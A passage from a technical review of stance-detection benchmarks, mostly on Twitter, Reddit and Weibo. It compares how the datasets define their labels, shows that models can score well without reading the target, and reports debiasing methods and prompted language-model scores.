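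*Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) tests stance detection on unfamiliar targets in Arabic. It adds 996 tweets to an existing dataset, Mawqif. Systems train on Mawqif's tweets, which are about COVID-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment. The new tweets are used only for testing, and their targets are women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. Three annotators labelled each new tweet *favor*, *against* or *none*, and a fourth settled disagreements.

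Women driving is close to women's empowerment, one of the training targets, while the other two targets are unlike anything in the training data. The benchmark therefore tests transfer to a related subject separately from transfer to a new one. The best fine-tuned encoder scored lower on the related target, with an F-avg of 65.9 on women driving and 72.2 on the other two targets combined. This suggests that a shared subject is a poor guide to how hard a target will be. It does not show that relatedness is useless, because the two tests use different training tweets and mixes of labels.

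### Support as belief

In RumourEval, a 2017 competition, a post "supports" a rumour if its author vouches for its truth, whether or not the author approves of what it describes. Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*, gave systems Twitter threads that begin with a rumour. A post denies the rumour if its author disputes its truth. A *query* asks for evidence, and a *comment* does not clearly help settle whether the rumour is true. Somebody who confirms that a gunman has taken hostages supports the rumour but presumably does not approve of the gunman. Journalists identified the rumours, and crowd workers labelled the posts.

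The target here is an earlier post, and a reply may make no sense without it. One thread starts with a report that ISIS flags are on display at a café siege in Sydney. One user replies "not ISIS flags", which is labelled *deny*. Another asks how the first person knows, which is labelled *query*. Someone else answers that question with "no she can't cos it's actually not". This is also labelled *deny*, but readers need the thread to know what "it" is and which claim the writer disputes. SemEval-2016 could not test this use of context because its annotators were given isolated tweets.

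Most replies to a rumour neither confirm nor dispute it. A program that always answered *comment* was right on 74.1 percent of the 2017 test, and four of the eight teams did worse. The winner reached 78.4 percent, labelling about 45 more posts correctly than the program. *RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaced accuracy with macro-F1. On the 2019 test, always answering *comment* gives an accuracy of 78.8 percent but a macro-F1 of only 0.22.

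The 2019 edition has 8,574 posts, including the earlier ones and new threads from Reddit. The Reddit threads run deeper, and Gorrell and colleagues noted that replies in them can be easy to misread. A reply of "absolutely!" looks like support, but it is a denial if it answers somebody who has just rejected the rumour. Workers had to pass a 51-question quiz before they could label Reddit posts. Opening posts also tend to get different labels on the two sites, because people on Twitter usually present a rumour as news (*support*), while people on Reddit often post one to have it debunked (*query*).

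*SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) extended the task to nine languages, including Czech, Polish, Hindi and Portuguese. Its 7,516 replies respond to tweets that fact-checkers had linked to 2,156 claims. Two or three native speakers labelled each reply as *confirming*, *rejecting*, *questioning* or *comment*. They also rated their confidence and gave a second choice when unsure. The dataset includes all of these answers, so researchers can see which replies the annotators found doubtful.

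*Comment* makes up 35 percent of the labels in SCRum-9 and 72 percent in RumourEval 2019. Part of the difference probably comes from sampling, because SCRum-9 uses only direct replies, and replies further down a thread tend to go off topic. The definitions also changed slightly. RumourEval labels a post by what its author says about the truth of the rumour, while SCRum-9 labels a reply by whether its author agrees with the tweet above it.

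### Whether a merger will happen

WT-WT, introduced in *Will-They-Won't-They* (Conforti, Berndt and colleagues, 2020), is by far the largest of these Twitter datasets, with 51,284 tweets about five proposed mergers. Four involved American health companies, and the fifth was Disney's purchase of 21st Century Fox. SemEval had relied on crowd workers, but ten economists (eight graduate students and two lecturers) labelled WT-WT, with between two and six of them labelling each tweet. The task needed some expertise because financial tweets are full of ticker symbols and regulatory jargon.

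The labels in WT-WT are *support*, *refute*, *comment* and *unrelated*. *Support* means the tweet says the merger will go ahead, and *refute* means it casts doubt on this. Neither label records whether the writer approves of the merger. One tweet warns that "#Cancer patients will suffer if @CVSHealth buys @Aetna" and calls the prospect terrible. Under the SemEval definitions, this tweet is plainly against the merger, but WT-WT labels it *comment* because it discusses the merger's effects without saying whether it will happen.

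The guidelines separate the labels in ways that a reader could hardly guess. "Cigna-Express Scripts deal unlikely to benefit consumers" is a *comment*, but a headline saying that the Department of Justice must block the same deal is a *refute*, because it mentions a possible obstacle. Both criticise the merger, so a language model given only the words "support" and "refute" may well label them alike. Its error would show that it did not know the convention.

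Many of these tweets pass on news, so their labels reflect what happened to the mergers. Regulators blocked two of the five, Anthem's purchase of Cigna and Aetna's of Humana, and these are the only two for which *refute* is more common than *support*. A model trained on text that reports a merger's outcome could use that information to help predict the labels, even without the tweets.

In WT-WT, one tweet can have opposite labels for different mergers, as a comment in VAST can for different topics. "Merger hopes for Aetna-Humana remain, Anthem-Cigna not so much" is labeled *support* for the first pair and *refute* for the second. WT-WT also tests transfer between industries. The best of eleven systems had a macro-F1 of 77.4 when trained and tested on health mergers, but 40.2 when trained on health mergers and tested on the Disney-Fox merger.

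About 41 percent of the tweets are comments and 38 percent are unrelated. The unrelated tweets came up in keyword searches, so they are harder to spot than VAST's random pairs. One unrelated tweet gives the combined revenue of CVS and Aetna without mentioning a merger. Another, from the Disney set, is about having a crush on the cartoon fox in *Robin Hood*.

Judging relevance was easier than judging stance for a classifier that used word and character sequences. It found 88 percent of the *unrelated* tweets, compared with 84 percent for a human expert who labelled a sample of the data. It found 44 percent of the *refute* tweets, while the expert found 90 percent. Some of its success with *unrelated* may come from overusing that label, which this measure does not penalise. But the gap on *refute* is so large that the two labels can hardly require the same skill.

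### Conversations and whole users

ZS-CSD brings together unseen targets and conversations. Ding, He and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection*, collected discussions from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and formed 17,063 pairs of conversation and target. A system must label the last post, using the earlier posts and knowing who wrote each one. In 82 percent of the pairs, the conversation is at least three posts long. None of the 45 targets in the test set occurs in training. (*C-MTCSD* (2025) describes a larger Chinese collection of the same kind, with 24,264 labelled examples.)

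For ZS-CSD, three expert annotators read each conversation and picked one or two targets on which people could clearly take sides. At least two annotators labelled each pair *favor*, *against* or *neutral*, and a panel resolved disagreements. Of the 280 targets, 113 are noun phrases and 167 are claims. *Favor* usually means approval when the target is a noun phrase, but when the target is a claim it means agreement that the claim is true or right. RumourEval's labels cover only belief and P-Stance's only approval, whereas ZS-CSD uses *favor* and *against* for both.

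*TwiUSD* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels the stance of people rather than single texts. The dataset covers 16,211 Twitter users and 47,757 tweets, about three per user. Domain experts labeled each user's political stance using the user's own posts and the accounts the user follows. Labeling users comes closer to measuring a person's view, which is what opinion researchers want, and the followed accounts help when a user's few tweets are uninformative.

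It also builds into the gold label an assumption that people agree with the accounts they follow. They often do, but journalists and opponents follow politicians too. If the experts treated following as evidence of agreement, a model that does the same will match them even when the inference is wrong. Detecting those errors would require an outside source, such as the survey answers that Joseph and colleagues compared with readers' judgements.

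### Four labels for taking no side

The table lists the datasets with their labels. RumourEval 2019 includes the posts from 2017.

| Dataset | Texts | Targets | Labels | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAST | 18,545 comment–target pairs | 5,634 topics | pro, con, neutral | crowd workers; a program for most neutrals |
| P-Stance | 21,574 tweets | 3 politicians | favor, against | crowd workers |
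| COVID-19-Stance | 6,133 tweets | Fauci and 3 policies | in favor, against, neither | crowd workers |
| Mawqif-XT | 996 Arabic tweets | 3 public issues | favor, against, none | 3 annotators, a fourth for disputes |
| RumourEval 2019 | 8,574 Twitter and Reddit posts | 446 rumours | support, deny, query, comment | crowd workers |
| SCRum-9 | 7,516 replies in 9 languages | the tweet above the reply | confirming, rejecting, questioning, comment | native speakers |
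| WT-WT | 51,284 tweets | 5 mergers | support, refute, comment, unrelated | 10 economists |
| ZS-CSD | 17,063 Weibo conversation–target pairs | 280 phrases and claims | favor, against, neutral | experts and researchers |
| TwiUSD | 16,211 Twitter users | politics | one stance per user | domain experts |

Papers tend to treat *neutral*, *none*, *comment* and *unrelated* as different names for the middle of a scale, but hardly any of the texts with these labels express a view between support and opposition. The tweet about cancer patients shows how much the definitions differ. If the target is the merger of CVS and Aetna, the tweet is labeled *comment* in WT-WT and would be *against* under the SemEval rules. If the target is the merger of Anthem and Cigna, it would be *unrelated* in WT-WT, *neither* in SemEval and *neutral* in VAST. P-Stance has no label for the second case.

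In COVID-19-Stance, *neither* mostly means that readers could not infer the author's side, as does the SemEval label it is modelled on. In Mawqif-XT, the official definition of *none* also includes irrelevant tweets, but Albalawi and colleagues removed off-topic tweets by hand before labelling, so few can remain. In VAST, *neutral* mostly means that the comment is about another subject. In ZS-CSD, *neutral* covers both irrelevant posts and authors who take no side. Experts chose the ZS-CSD targets to fit the conversations, so an irrelevant post usually belongs to a discussion in which other people are arguing about the target.

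*Comment* is different again, because the writer of a comment may hold a strong and obvious opinion. In WT-WT, that opinion is about a different question from the one the labels cover. In RumourEval, Derczynski and colleagues note that comments often express implicit support, since a person who does not dispute a rumour may well believe it. SCRum-9 also labels unrelated replies as *comment*, while WT-WT gives them a separate label.

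Recent language models perform very differently on two of these neutral classes. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested five models on VAST and ZS-CSD with the same definition of *neutral*. On VAST, *neutral* was the easiest label for all five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a neutral F1 of 82 on VAST and 59 on ZS-CSD. Its F1 for both *favor* and *against* was higher on ZS-CSD's Chinese conversations, so general trouble with Chinese or with long threads can't explain the drop. F1 also depends on how common a label is, so part of the drop may not reflect difficulty. Still, the result fits the idea that VAST's neutral examples test relevance, while those in ZS-CSD often require judging whether a participant in an argument has taken a side.

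Researchers still use these datasets side by side. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026), for example, covers SemEval-2016, COVID-19-Stance and WT-WT in one set of experiments. A method that does well on all three is probably robust, but an average of the three scores has no clear meaning. In WT-WT's macro-F1, *comment* and *unrelated* carry half the weight, and *support* and *refute* concern a prediction. SemEval's F-avg leaves out the F1 for *neither*, so that class affects the score only through misclassifications. If a model gets better at recognizing that a comment is unrelated to the given topic, and its F1 on VAST's neutral class rises by nine points, that alone raises its macro-F1 on VAST by three points. Its score on P-Stance need not change.

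## How much can be predicted without reading the target

On most Twitter benchmarks, a classifier that never sees the target scores about as well as one that does. Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) showed this in *tWT–WT* by training BERT twice on each of six datasets, once with only the tweet as input and once with the tweet followed by the target. The version without the target, called a target-oblivious model, should do clearly worse if a classifier needs the target to predict the labels.

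On SemEval-2016, the target-oblivious model labelled 70.8 percent of the test tweets correctly, compared with 73.8 percent for the model with the target. On WT-WT, Kaushal and colleagues tested the models on each of the four health mergers in turn, after training on the other three. Both models had an average macro-F1 of 72.0, just below a human expert's 73.6. The target-oblivious model scored higher than the expert on two of the mergers.

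The table gives macro-F1 for all six datasets.

| Dataset | Most common label | Tweet only | Tweet and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 24.3 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Multi-Target (pairs of politicians) | 19.7 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| RumourEval 2017 | 21.3 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| RumourEval 2019 | 22.3 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Encryption debate | 46.4 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| WT-WT, health mergers | 14.8 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
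| WT-WT, Disney–Fox | 16.1 | 34.7 | 43.3 |

The encryption result is unsurprising, because that dataset has only one target and adding the same words to every tweet gives a model no information. On the Disney–Fox merger, the model given the target scored almost nine points higher than the one without it, after both had trained on health mergers. Words learnt from health news presumably don't help much with news about film studios, but a model given the target can at least compare the companies in it with those in the tweet.

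### One target per tweet

The target adds little because tweets are rarely labeled for more than one. The share of tweets with multiple targets is 2 percent in WT-WT, 0.9 percent in the Multi-Target dataset, and zero in the other four datasets. A classifier can therefore often infer the target from the tweet. A SemEval tweet about unborn babies almost certainly belongs to the abortion set, so the words "legalization of abortion" add little information.

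The majority baseline, which uses only the target, also does well on SemEval-2016. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, put its accuracy at 67 percent, and the published label counts give 66.2 percent. Accuracy is therefore about 66 percent from the target alone, 71 percent from the tweet alone and 74 percent from both, so the tweet and the target largely provide the same information. A model that recognises a climate tweet by its vocabulary can guess *favor*, as the majority baseline does, because that is the most common label for the target.

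A dataset can test whether a model uses the target only if it pairs the same text with targets that need different labels. VAST does this for some of its comments, but *LASTIST* (2025) notes that datasets with several labelled targets per text are still scarce and mostly in English.

### Words, punctuation and tone

Kaushal and colleagues looked for words in WT-WT that could give away the label. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

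PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The five highest-scoring words for *refute* were "urges", "blocked", "sues", "blocks" and "block". "Block" appears in 21.8 percent of the *refute* tweets about health mergers. The top words for *support* included "approves", "shareholder" and "billion". "Billion" appears in 26.2 percent of the *support* tweets, presumably because reports of a deal often include its price.

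"Spurious", the term Kaushal and colleagues use for such cues, seems too harsh for "blocks", because a regulator who blocks a merger does make it less likely, and a careful reader would rely on that word too. The word becomes a shortcut if a model predicts *refute* regardless of which merger the regulator blocked, or whether a judge refused to block it. "Billion" is a weaker clue, since a high price is little evidence of whether a merger will happen.

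Some texts reveal their stance without the target. In *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, Li and Scarton (2023) had two annotators read Twitter replies from RumourEval 2019 without seeing the rumour. The annotators judged each reply's stance and said whether they needed the rumour to do so. They could identify 72 percent of the denials in the test set without it, but only 30 percent of the queries and 13 percent of the supporting replies. "Fake news", for example, is a denial whatever the rumour is. Punctuation also helps identify stance. Kaushal and colleagues found a question mark in more than 75 percent of the queries and in 11 percent of the other posts. A target-oblivious model can legitimately label such replies correctly, but this is no evidence that it could handle a reply like "no she can't", whose stance depends on the rumour.

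Tone also varies with the label in WT-WT, although the direction that Kaushal and colleagues report looks reversed. They used a sentiment model trained on film reviews to score each tweet from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Tweets that *support* a merger averaged 0.237, and tweets that *refute* one averaged 0.657. These averages would make news of approvals more negative than news of lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with words like "approves" and "sues".

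Low scores seem to indicate negative tone elsewhere in the paper, where 75 percent of RumourEval's denials score below 0.1. The two WT-WT averages may have been swapped, or a model trained on film reviews may score financial news incorrectly. Either way, the averages are about one and a half standard deviations apart, so a classifier could learn to use tone.

### Adding pairs that need the target

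Kaushal and colleagues next built tWT-WT (Targeted WT-WT), a version of the dataset on which a target-oblivious model is bound to do badly. They kept the tweets and added new targets by rule, in three steps:

1. They gave each merger a negated target, which says that the merger will not happen. A tweet labelled *support* for the merger gets the label *refute* for the negated target, and the reverse.
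2. They took each tweet that had only one target and a label other than *unrelated*, and paired it with a different merger. The new pair gets the label *unrelated*.
3. They also paired negated targets with half of the *comment* examples and three quarters of the *unrelated* ones, leaving the labels unchanged. Without this step, a negated target would always mean *support* or *refute*.

The tweet "The Anthem-Cigna discord compounds the uncertainty over the future of their merger" is labeled *refute* when the target is that Anthem and Cigna will merge. The label becomes *support* if the target is that they will not merge, and *unrelated* if the target is the merger of CVS and Aetna. A model that is given only the tweet can get at most one of the three right. The finished dataset has 111,596 pairs, with roughly one *refute*, three *comment* and five *unrelated* pairs for each *support* pair.

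On the health mergers, the target-oblivious model scored 26.4 on tWT-WT, compared with 22.2 for random guessing. BERT with the target scored 51.0. TAN, an older network designed to pick out the words in a tweet that matter for the target, scored 25.8, which suggests that it makes almost no use of the target. On Disney–Fox, BERT scored 16.3 without the target and 36.5 with it.

The low target-oblivious score follows from how Kaushal and colleagues built the dataset, so it confirms that the repair worked but adds nothing to what the first experiment showed about BERT. BERT's score of 51.0 is more informative, but it could come largely from judging relevance, because about half of the pairs are *unrelated*. With this mix of labels, a program that recognised every *unrelated* pair and answered *comment* to everything else would score about 44. VAST's randomly generated neutral examples also test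 whether a model can judge relevance.

The drop from 72.0 to 51.0 may also exaggerate how much BERT relied on shortcuts, because some of it may come from a change of model. The version of BERT trained on tweets was unstable on tWT-WT when it received the target, so Kaushal and colleagues used a general-purpose BERT for that test.

Some of the new labels are doubtful too. In WT-WT, *refute* covers tweets that cast doubt on a merger, but doubting that something will happen is weaker than saying it won't. The Anthem–Cigna tweet mentions only uncertainty, so a careful reader might not accept *support* for the negated target. The added *unrelated* pairs are probably more reliable. Kaushal and colleagues say WT-WT's collection and annotation procedure rules out errors in adding them, although news about one health merger can be relevant to another, especially when both involve Aetna. Scores from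 different papers may also be hard to compare, because Kaushal and colleagues let researchers choose how to word the targets.

### Changing the target for a trained model

Comparing models trained with and without the target shows how much the target adds to the score. It doesn't show whether a model uses the target it is given, because a model can use the target and still score no higher than one given only the tweet. A more direct test is to change the target given to a trained model and check whether its answers change.

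Li and Scarton tested whether a BERT model trained on RumourEval used the rumour when classifying replies. They replaced each rumour with an unrelated one, so most replies should have become *comment*. Among replies whose stance the annotators could not judge without the rumour, the model's answer stayed the same for 82.9 percent of denials and 54.1 percent of supporting replies. The model was trained with the rumour as input, but it mostly answered as if it had been given only the reply.

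Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SSR*, found the same behaviour on SemEval-2016. One tweet mocks Hillary Clinton's claim to have been transparent by asking about her deleted emails. BERT labelled it *against* whether the target was Clinton, the feminist movement or atheism.

They then built two larger tests from the SemEval test tweets. For the first, they paired tweets with other SemEval targets that the tweets did not mention, and labelled all 3,978 pairs *none*. BERT scored 47.1 with the target and 32.0 without it, so it made some use of the target. These scores can't be the usual F-avg, which would be zero for every model on a set with no *favor* or *against* labels. The order of the models is therefore safer to interpret than the size of the gap.

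The second test negated the targets and swapped the *favor* and *against* labels. BERT scored 17.4 with the target and 17.6 without it. A model that gives the same answers as before will score about this badly, because nearly all of its correct *favor* and *against* answers become wrong. However, the negations were often odd, such as "NOT Hillary Clinton", and the training data had no targets like that. The result shows that BERT did not learn to handle negated targets from data that lacked them, but not that it ignores targets altogether.

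### Subtracting what the text predicts

CRAB, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose in their debiasing paper, tries to stop a model from relying on the text alone. The name stands for "counterfactual reasoning and adversarial bias learning". For each label, the model produces a score *d* from the text, a score *t* from the target and a score *c* from the two together. At test time, CRAB estimates what the model would have answered from the text alone and subtracts it:

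debiased score = log σ(d + t + c) − log σ(d + a + a)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *a* is a learnt constant that replaces the target-dependent scores. The calculation is counterfactual because it estimates what the model would have predicted if given only the text.

Suppose the input is the tweet about Clinton's emails with atheism as the target. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *t* and *a* be zero and use these invented scores:

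| Label | d | c | log σ(d + c) | log σ(d) | Debiased score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| against | 2 | −1 | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| neither | −1 | 1 | −0.69 | −1.31 | 0.62 |

An ordinary model would answer *against*, which has the higher score before the subtraction. But the text alone already made *against* very likely. Adding the target lowered that score and raised the score for *neither*, so CRAB answers *neither*.

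This method may also remove useful information from the text. To limit this, Yuan and colleagues train the text-only part to predict stance but to do badly at telling whether the text mentions the target and whether it takes any stance toward it. The subtraction should then mostly remove habits of wording.

CRAB raised BERT's F-avg on the SemEval test from 69.2 to 71.5. The gain was much larger on Donald Trump, a target absent from the training data, where the score rose from 28.1 to 40.8. Always answering *against* would score 29.7 on this target, slightly more than ordinary BERT. On the tweets with replaced targets, the score rose from 47.1 to 56.9, so CRAB made the model less dependent on the wording of the tweets. It did little to help the model handle negation, as the score on negated targets rose only from 17.4 to 18.0.

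*Stanceformer* (Garg and Caragea, 2024) increases the attention a model gives to the words of the target. This raised the average F-avg on four SemEval targets from 64.2 to 66.0 for a BERT model trained on tweets. Since a model can do nearly as well on SemEval without the target, a gain of this size is weak evidence that the model uses the target more.

Another approach is to change the training data. Liu, Yap and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework*, had linguists add a second target from the text of SemEval tweets, chosen to need a different label. For example, "So can unborn children have rights now?" is in favour of "unborn children" and against "abortion". This produced 1,500 new tweet-target pairs with human labels, which avoids the doubtful labels that tWT-WT's rules can create.

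Liu, Chieu and Chen (2023) automated this idea with Vicuna-13B, a small open language model, in *Multi-label and Multi-target Sampling of Machine Annotation for Computational Stance Detection*. Vicuna labelled SemEval's training tweets for their original targets and for noun phrases in the text. Liu and colleagues kept about 1,200 of the new pairs whose labels conflicted with the original ones, then trained a smaller classifier on Vicuna's labels. Adding the conflicting pairs raised the classifier's macro-F1 from 55.1 to only 55.5 on SemEval, but from 39.1 to 63.3 on VAST. Part of the gain on VAST may come from the form of the new targets, since VAST also uses noun phrases. Still, one would expect this pattern if the extra pairs taught the classifier to use the target, because doing so hardly improves scores on SemEval but does improve them on VAST.

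### Whether prompted models use the target

A zero-shot prompted model has not learnt word cues from a benchmark's labelled examples, unless they were in its training data, but it may still give too little weight to the target. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and two open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, on SemEval's atheism tweets, with the target worded as "atheism", "no belief in gods", "religion" or "believe in god". For the last two, they swapped *favor* and *against* in the gold labels. A model that can do the task should score about the same on all four versions, but the models scored much higher on "religion" than on "atheism".

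Perhaps "religion" is an easier target, because many of the tweets praise God or quote the Bible without mentioning atheism. But a model that ignored the target and answered *favor* to every devout tweet would show the same pattern, because it would be right when the target was religion and wrong when it was atheism. The F1 scores are consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require counting how often a model's answer to the same tweet changed when the target was reversed.

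Other results suggest that GPT-3.5 did rely partly on tone. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt scored 25.2 on atheism, compared with 66.8 to 73.3 on the other four Task A targets. Garg and Caragea got a similar atheism score of 24.9. Always answering *against* would have scored 42.1. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 tended to answer *favor* too often for texts with a positive tone and *against* too often for negative ones, and instructions to disregard sentiment did not reliably help. But GPT-3.5's score on atheism rose to 65.0 when the prompt included four worked examples with reasoning, so it could evidently read the tweets well enough but needed help applying the target.

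When a model scores lower without the target, the reason can be unclear. Li and Scarton gave a LLaMA model the RumourEval replies with and without the rumour, and it scored 41.9 and 25.6 respectively on a measure that gives extra weight to *support* and *deny*. Including the rumour raised the score from 31.9 to 68.5 on replies that people could judge without it, but only from 22.7 to 31.8 on replies that required it. The model may have scored lower without the rumour simply because the prompt asked it to judge a reply to nothing.

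These models are now several generations old, and few studies have directly tested newer ones by swapping the target. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) reports that language models score lower when given background about the target from Wikipedia or a web search.

Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison of five models on VAST and ZS-CSD is more encouraging. On the 2,584 test examples from ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 confused *favor* with *against* only 35 times, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 101 times. Many of the targets are full claims, and Li and colleagues note that these often include negations or conditions. A model that ignored the wording of the target would probably confuse the two labels more often than GPT-5.6 did.

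All five models did worse on claims than on noun phrases. GPT-5.6's macro-F1 was 70.7 on claims and 78.0 on noun phrases, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 70.1 and 76.2. The two groups contain different conversations, so the type of target may not be the cause. Pairing the same conversation with a claim and its negation would remove that difference and show how often a model reverses its answer.

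## What language models score, and whether they had seen the test data

A prompted language model replies with text, so researchers need a prompt and a rule for turning each reply into a stance label. Early tests of ChatGPT used very short prompts. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) pasted in a SemEval tweet, asked for the attitude of the sentence to the target "Hillary Clinton", and told the model to select from "favor, against or neutral". In one of the tweets, the writer hopes that young women can be "proud of the 1st woman president" but never names Clinton. ChatGPT often replied in whole sentences, so the researchers picked out the labels by hand. For P-Stance, which has no neutral label, they left out that option.

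A prompt this short doesn't explain what the labels cover. SemEval's annotators had a list of reasons for choosing *favor*, which included passing on somebody else's praise, but the prompt omits that rule. Recent prompts are more detailed. In their 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues defined *favor* as support or approval and *against* as opposition, rejection or criticism. *Neutral* covered texts that were unrelated, merely informational or too ambiguous, or that took no discernible stance. They also restricted one model's output to one of the three labels.

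Without such a restriction, the rule for stray replies affects the score. Cruickshank and Ng (2023), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, told models to respond with a single word, but Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, averaged 22 words. They assigned a label if the reply contained words signalling only that label, and otherwise counted the reply as *neutral*. A reply that signals several labels, or none, is therefore marked correct on a neutral item even if the model did not classify the item.

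Some models often gave replies that did not contain exactly one label. Under one prompting scheme, only about 37 percent of Phi-2's replies seem to have been valid, meaning that they contained exactly one label. Cruickshank and Ng's caption describes this figure as accuracy on the valid replies, but the table almost certainly gives the share of replies that were valid. It lists another model, UL2, at 100 percent under nearly every prompt, yet Cruickshank and Ng write elsewhere that only about half of all valid replies were correct.

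### Results from 2023

The first published ChatGPT scores on SemEval-2016, from December 2022, covered three targets. Aiyappa and colleagues report them as 78.0 for Clinton, 72.6 for the feminist movement and 59.3 for abortion. Without any labelled examples, ChatGPT beat the organisers' word classifier by 19 points on Clinton and 15 on the feminist movement. On abortion it scored seven points lower than the classifier, which had learnt each side's vocabulary from labelled tweets.

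Cruickshank and Ng tested ten open models with 2.7 to 40 billion parameters on six Twitter datasets, including SemEval-2016 and WT-WT. They compared seven prompting schemes, from a bare instruction to a chain of six prompts that has the model answer as three kinds of expert, argue for each side and then choose a stance. No model or scheme was best on every dataset. The best combination for each dataset usually came close to the supervised baseline or beat it, but this overstates the language models' performance because the best of about 70 combinations was picked after seeing the results.

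Two of the seven prompts left out the target, as in the target-oblivious test. On SemEval-2016, UL2's F1 was 0.40 with the most basic prompt, which didn't name the target, and 0.68 with one that did. BERT lost only two points without the target, but unlike UL2 it had learnt word cues from labelled tweets. UL2's lower score may also be partly due to the odd wording of a prompt that requests a stance without naming a target.

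Cruickshank and Ng also fine-tuned some of the models on five datasets and tested them on the sixth. This often lowered their scores, and UL2's fell to 0.47 on SemEval-2016. Across the six datasets, "support" sometimes means approval and sometimes means belief, so training on one can cause a model to mislabel examples from another.

### The October 2026 comparison

Li and colleagues ran five prompted models on the full test sets of VAST and ZS-CSD. Four are general-purpose language models. The fifth, TypeSafe AI's Jev, chooses from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. For comparison, they fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 on each dataset's training examples. The table gives macro-F1 over all three labels.

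| Model | VAST | ZS-CSD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 79.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 74.5 | 56.1 |

On VAST, all seven scores lie within about six points of each other. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters ties with Claude Sonnet 5, and one with 7 billion scores slightly above GPT-5.6. The second gap could be chance, since it amounts to about 24 of 3,006 examples in accuracy and Li and colleagues trained the Qwen model only once. Scores have risen since the original 2020 paper, whose best model scored 66.5, but VAST now barely distinguishes a small fine-tuned model from a large general one.

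On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 score more than 11 points above everything else, and about 30 points above the 43.8 that the best system in the dataset's own paper reached in 2025. Fine-tuning helped less here than on VAST. One likely reason is that a model can easily learn the convention behind VAST's randomly paired neutral examples, but it can't learn to follow an argument between several people as easily from a few thousand examples.

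The models also make different kinds of errors on ZS-CSD. GPT-5.6 got 655 of the 2,584 examples wrong, and in 620 of these either the gold label or the model's answer was *neutral*. Claude Sonnet 5 got 710 wrong, 609 of them involving *neutral* in the same way. Jev got 1,075 wrong, and in more than a third of these it confused *favor* with *against*. So the two strongest models rarely confuse the two sides, and differ from the annotators mainly over whether the writer took a side. Careful readers might also disagree about some of those cases.

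Longer conversations were harder for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 scored 79.7 on conversations of two posts and 68.2 on those with six or more, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 74.8 to 70.1. Jev's score fell only from 57.0 to 54.0, so length does not explain why it did so much worse than GPT-5.6.

The test conditions were not ideal for the large models. Li and colleagues switched off reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 examples per request and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25, with an instruction to judge each independently, while the other prompted models got one at a time. Batching may have reduced the large models' accuracy. It could also have helped them, since VAST pairs many comments with several targets, and a model given those pairs together can detect that only the target differs.

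OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, and the whole run on VAST cost only $3.90 for GPT-5.6 and $0.07 for Jev. The scores are therefore better read as what two good models achieved at low cost than as the limit of the technology.

### Several prompts instead of one

Researchers have also tried to raise scores by splitting the task into steps. Sabbaghan, Zareian Jahromi and Caragea (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection*, use one model in two roles, which they call manager and worker. Their method, SMART-D, has three steps:

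1. The manager reads the tweet and the target, decides on three to seven workers, and gives each one an aspect to examine, such as sarcasm or remarks about a rival.
2. Each worker writes two to four sentences about its aspect, without naming a label.
3. The manager reads the workers' notes and chooses the label.

The method takes five to nine model calls per tweet. The table compares it with a single plain prompt and with a version that always uses one worker. It reports what the paper calls macro-F1 for Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 3.2 24B.

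| Dataset | Model | Plain prompt | One worker | SMART-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19-Stance | Gemini | 82.1 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| | Llama | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.3 |
| | Mistral | 67.8 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| SemEval-2016 | Gemini | 80.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| | Llama | 80.2 | 81.9 | 82.9 |
| | Mistral | 77.2 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| P-Stance | Gemini | 87.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| | Llama | 86.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| | Mistral | 81.9 | 82.9 | 85.5 |

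A single worker provides about four fifths of the gains on COVID-19-Stance. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the model write an interpretation before it chooses a label. Taking a vote among five separate answers, a common technique, raised the plain scores by less than one point.

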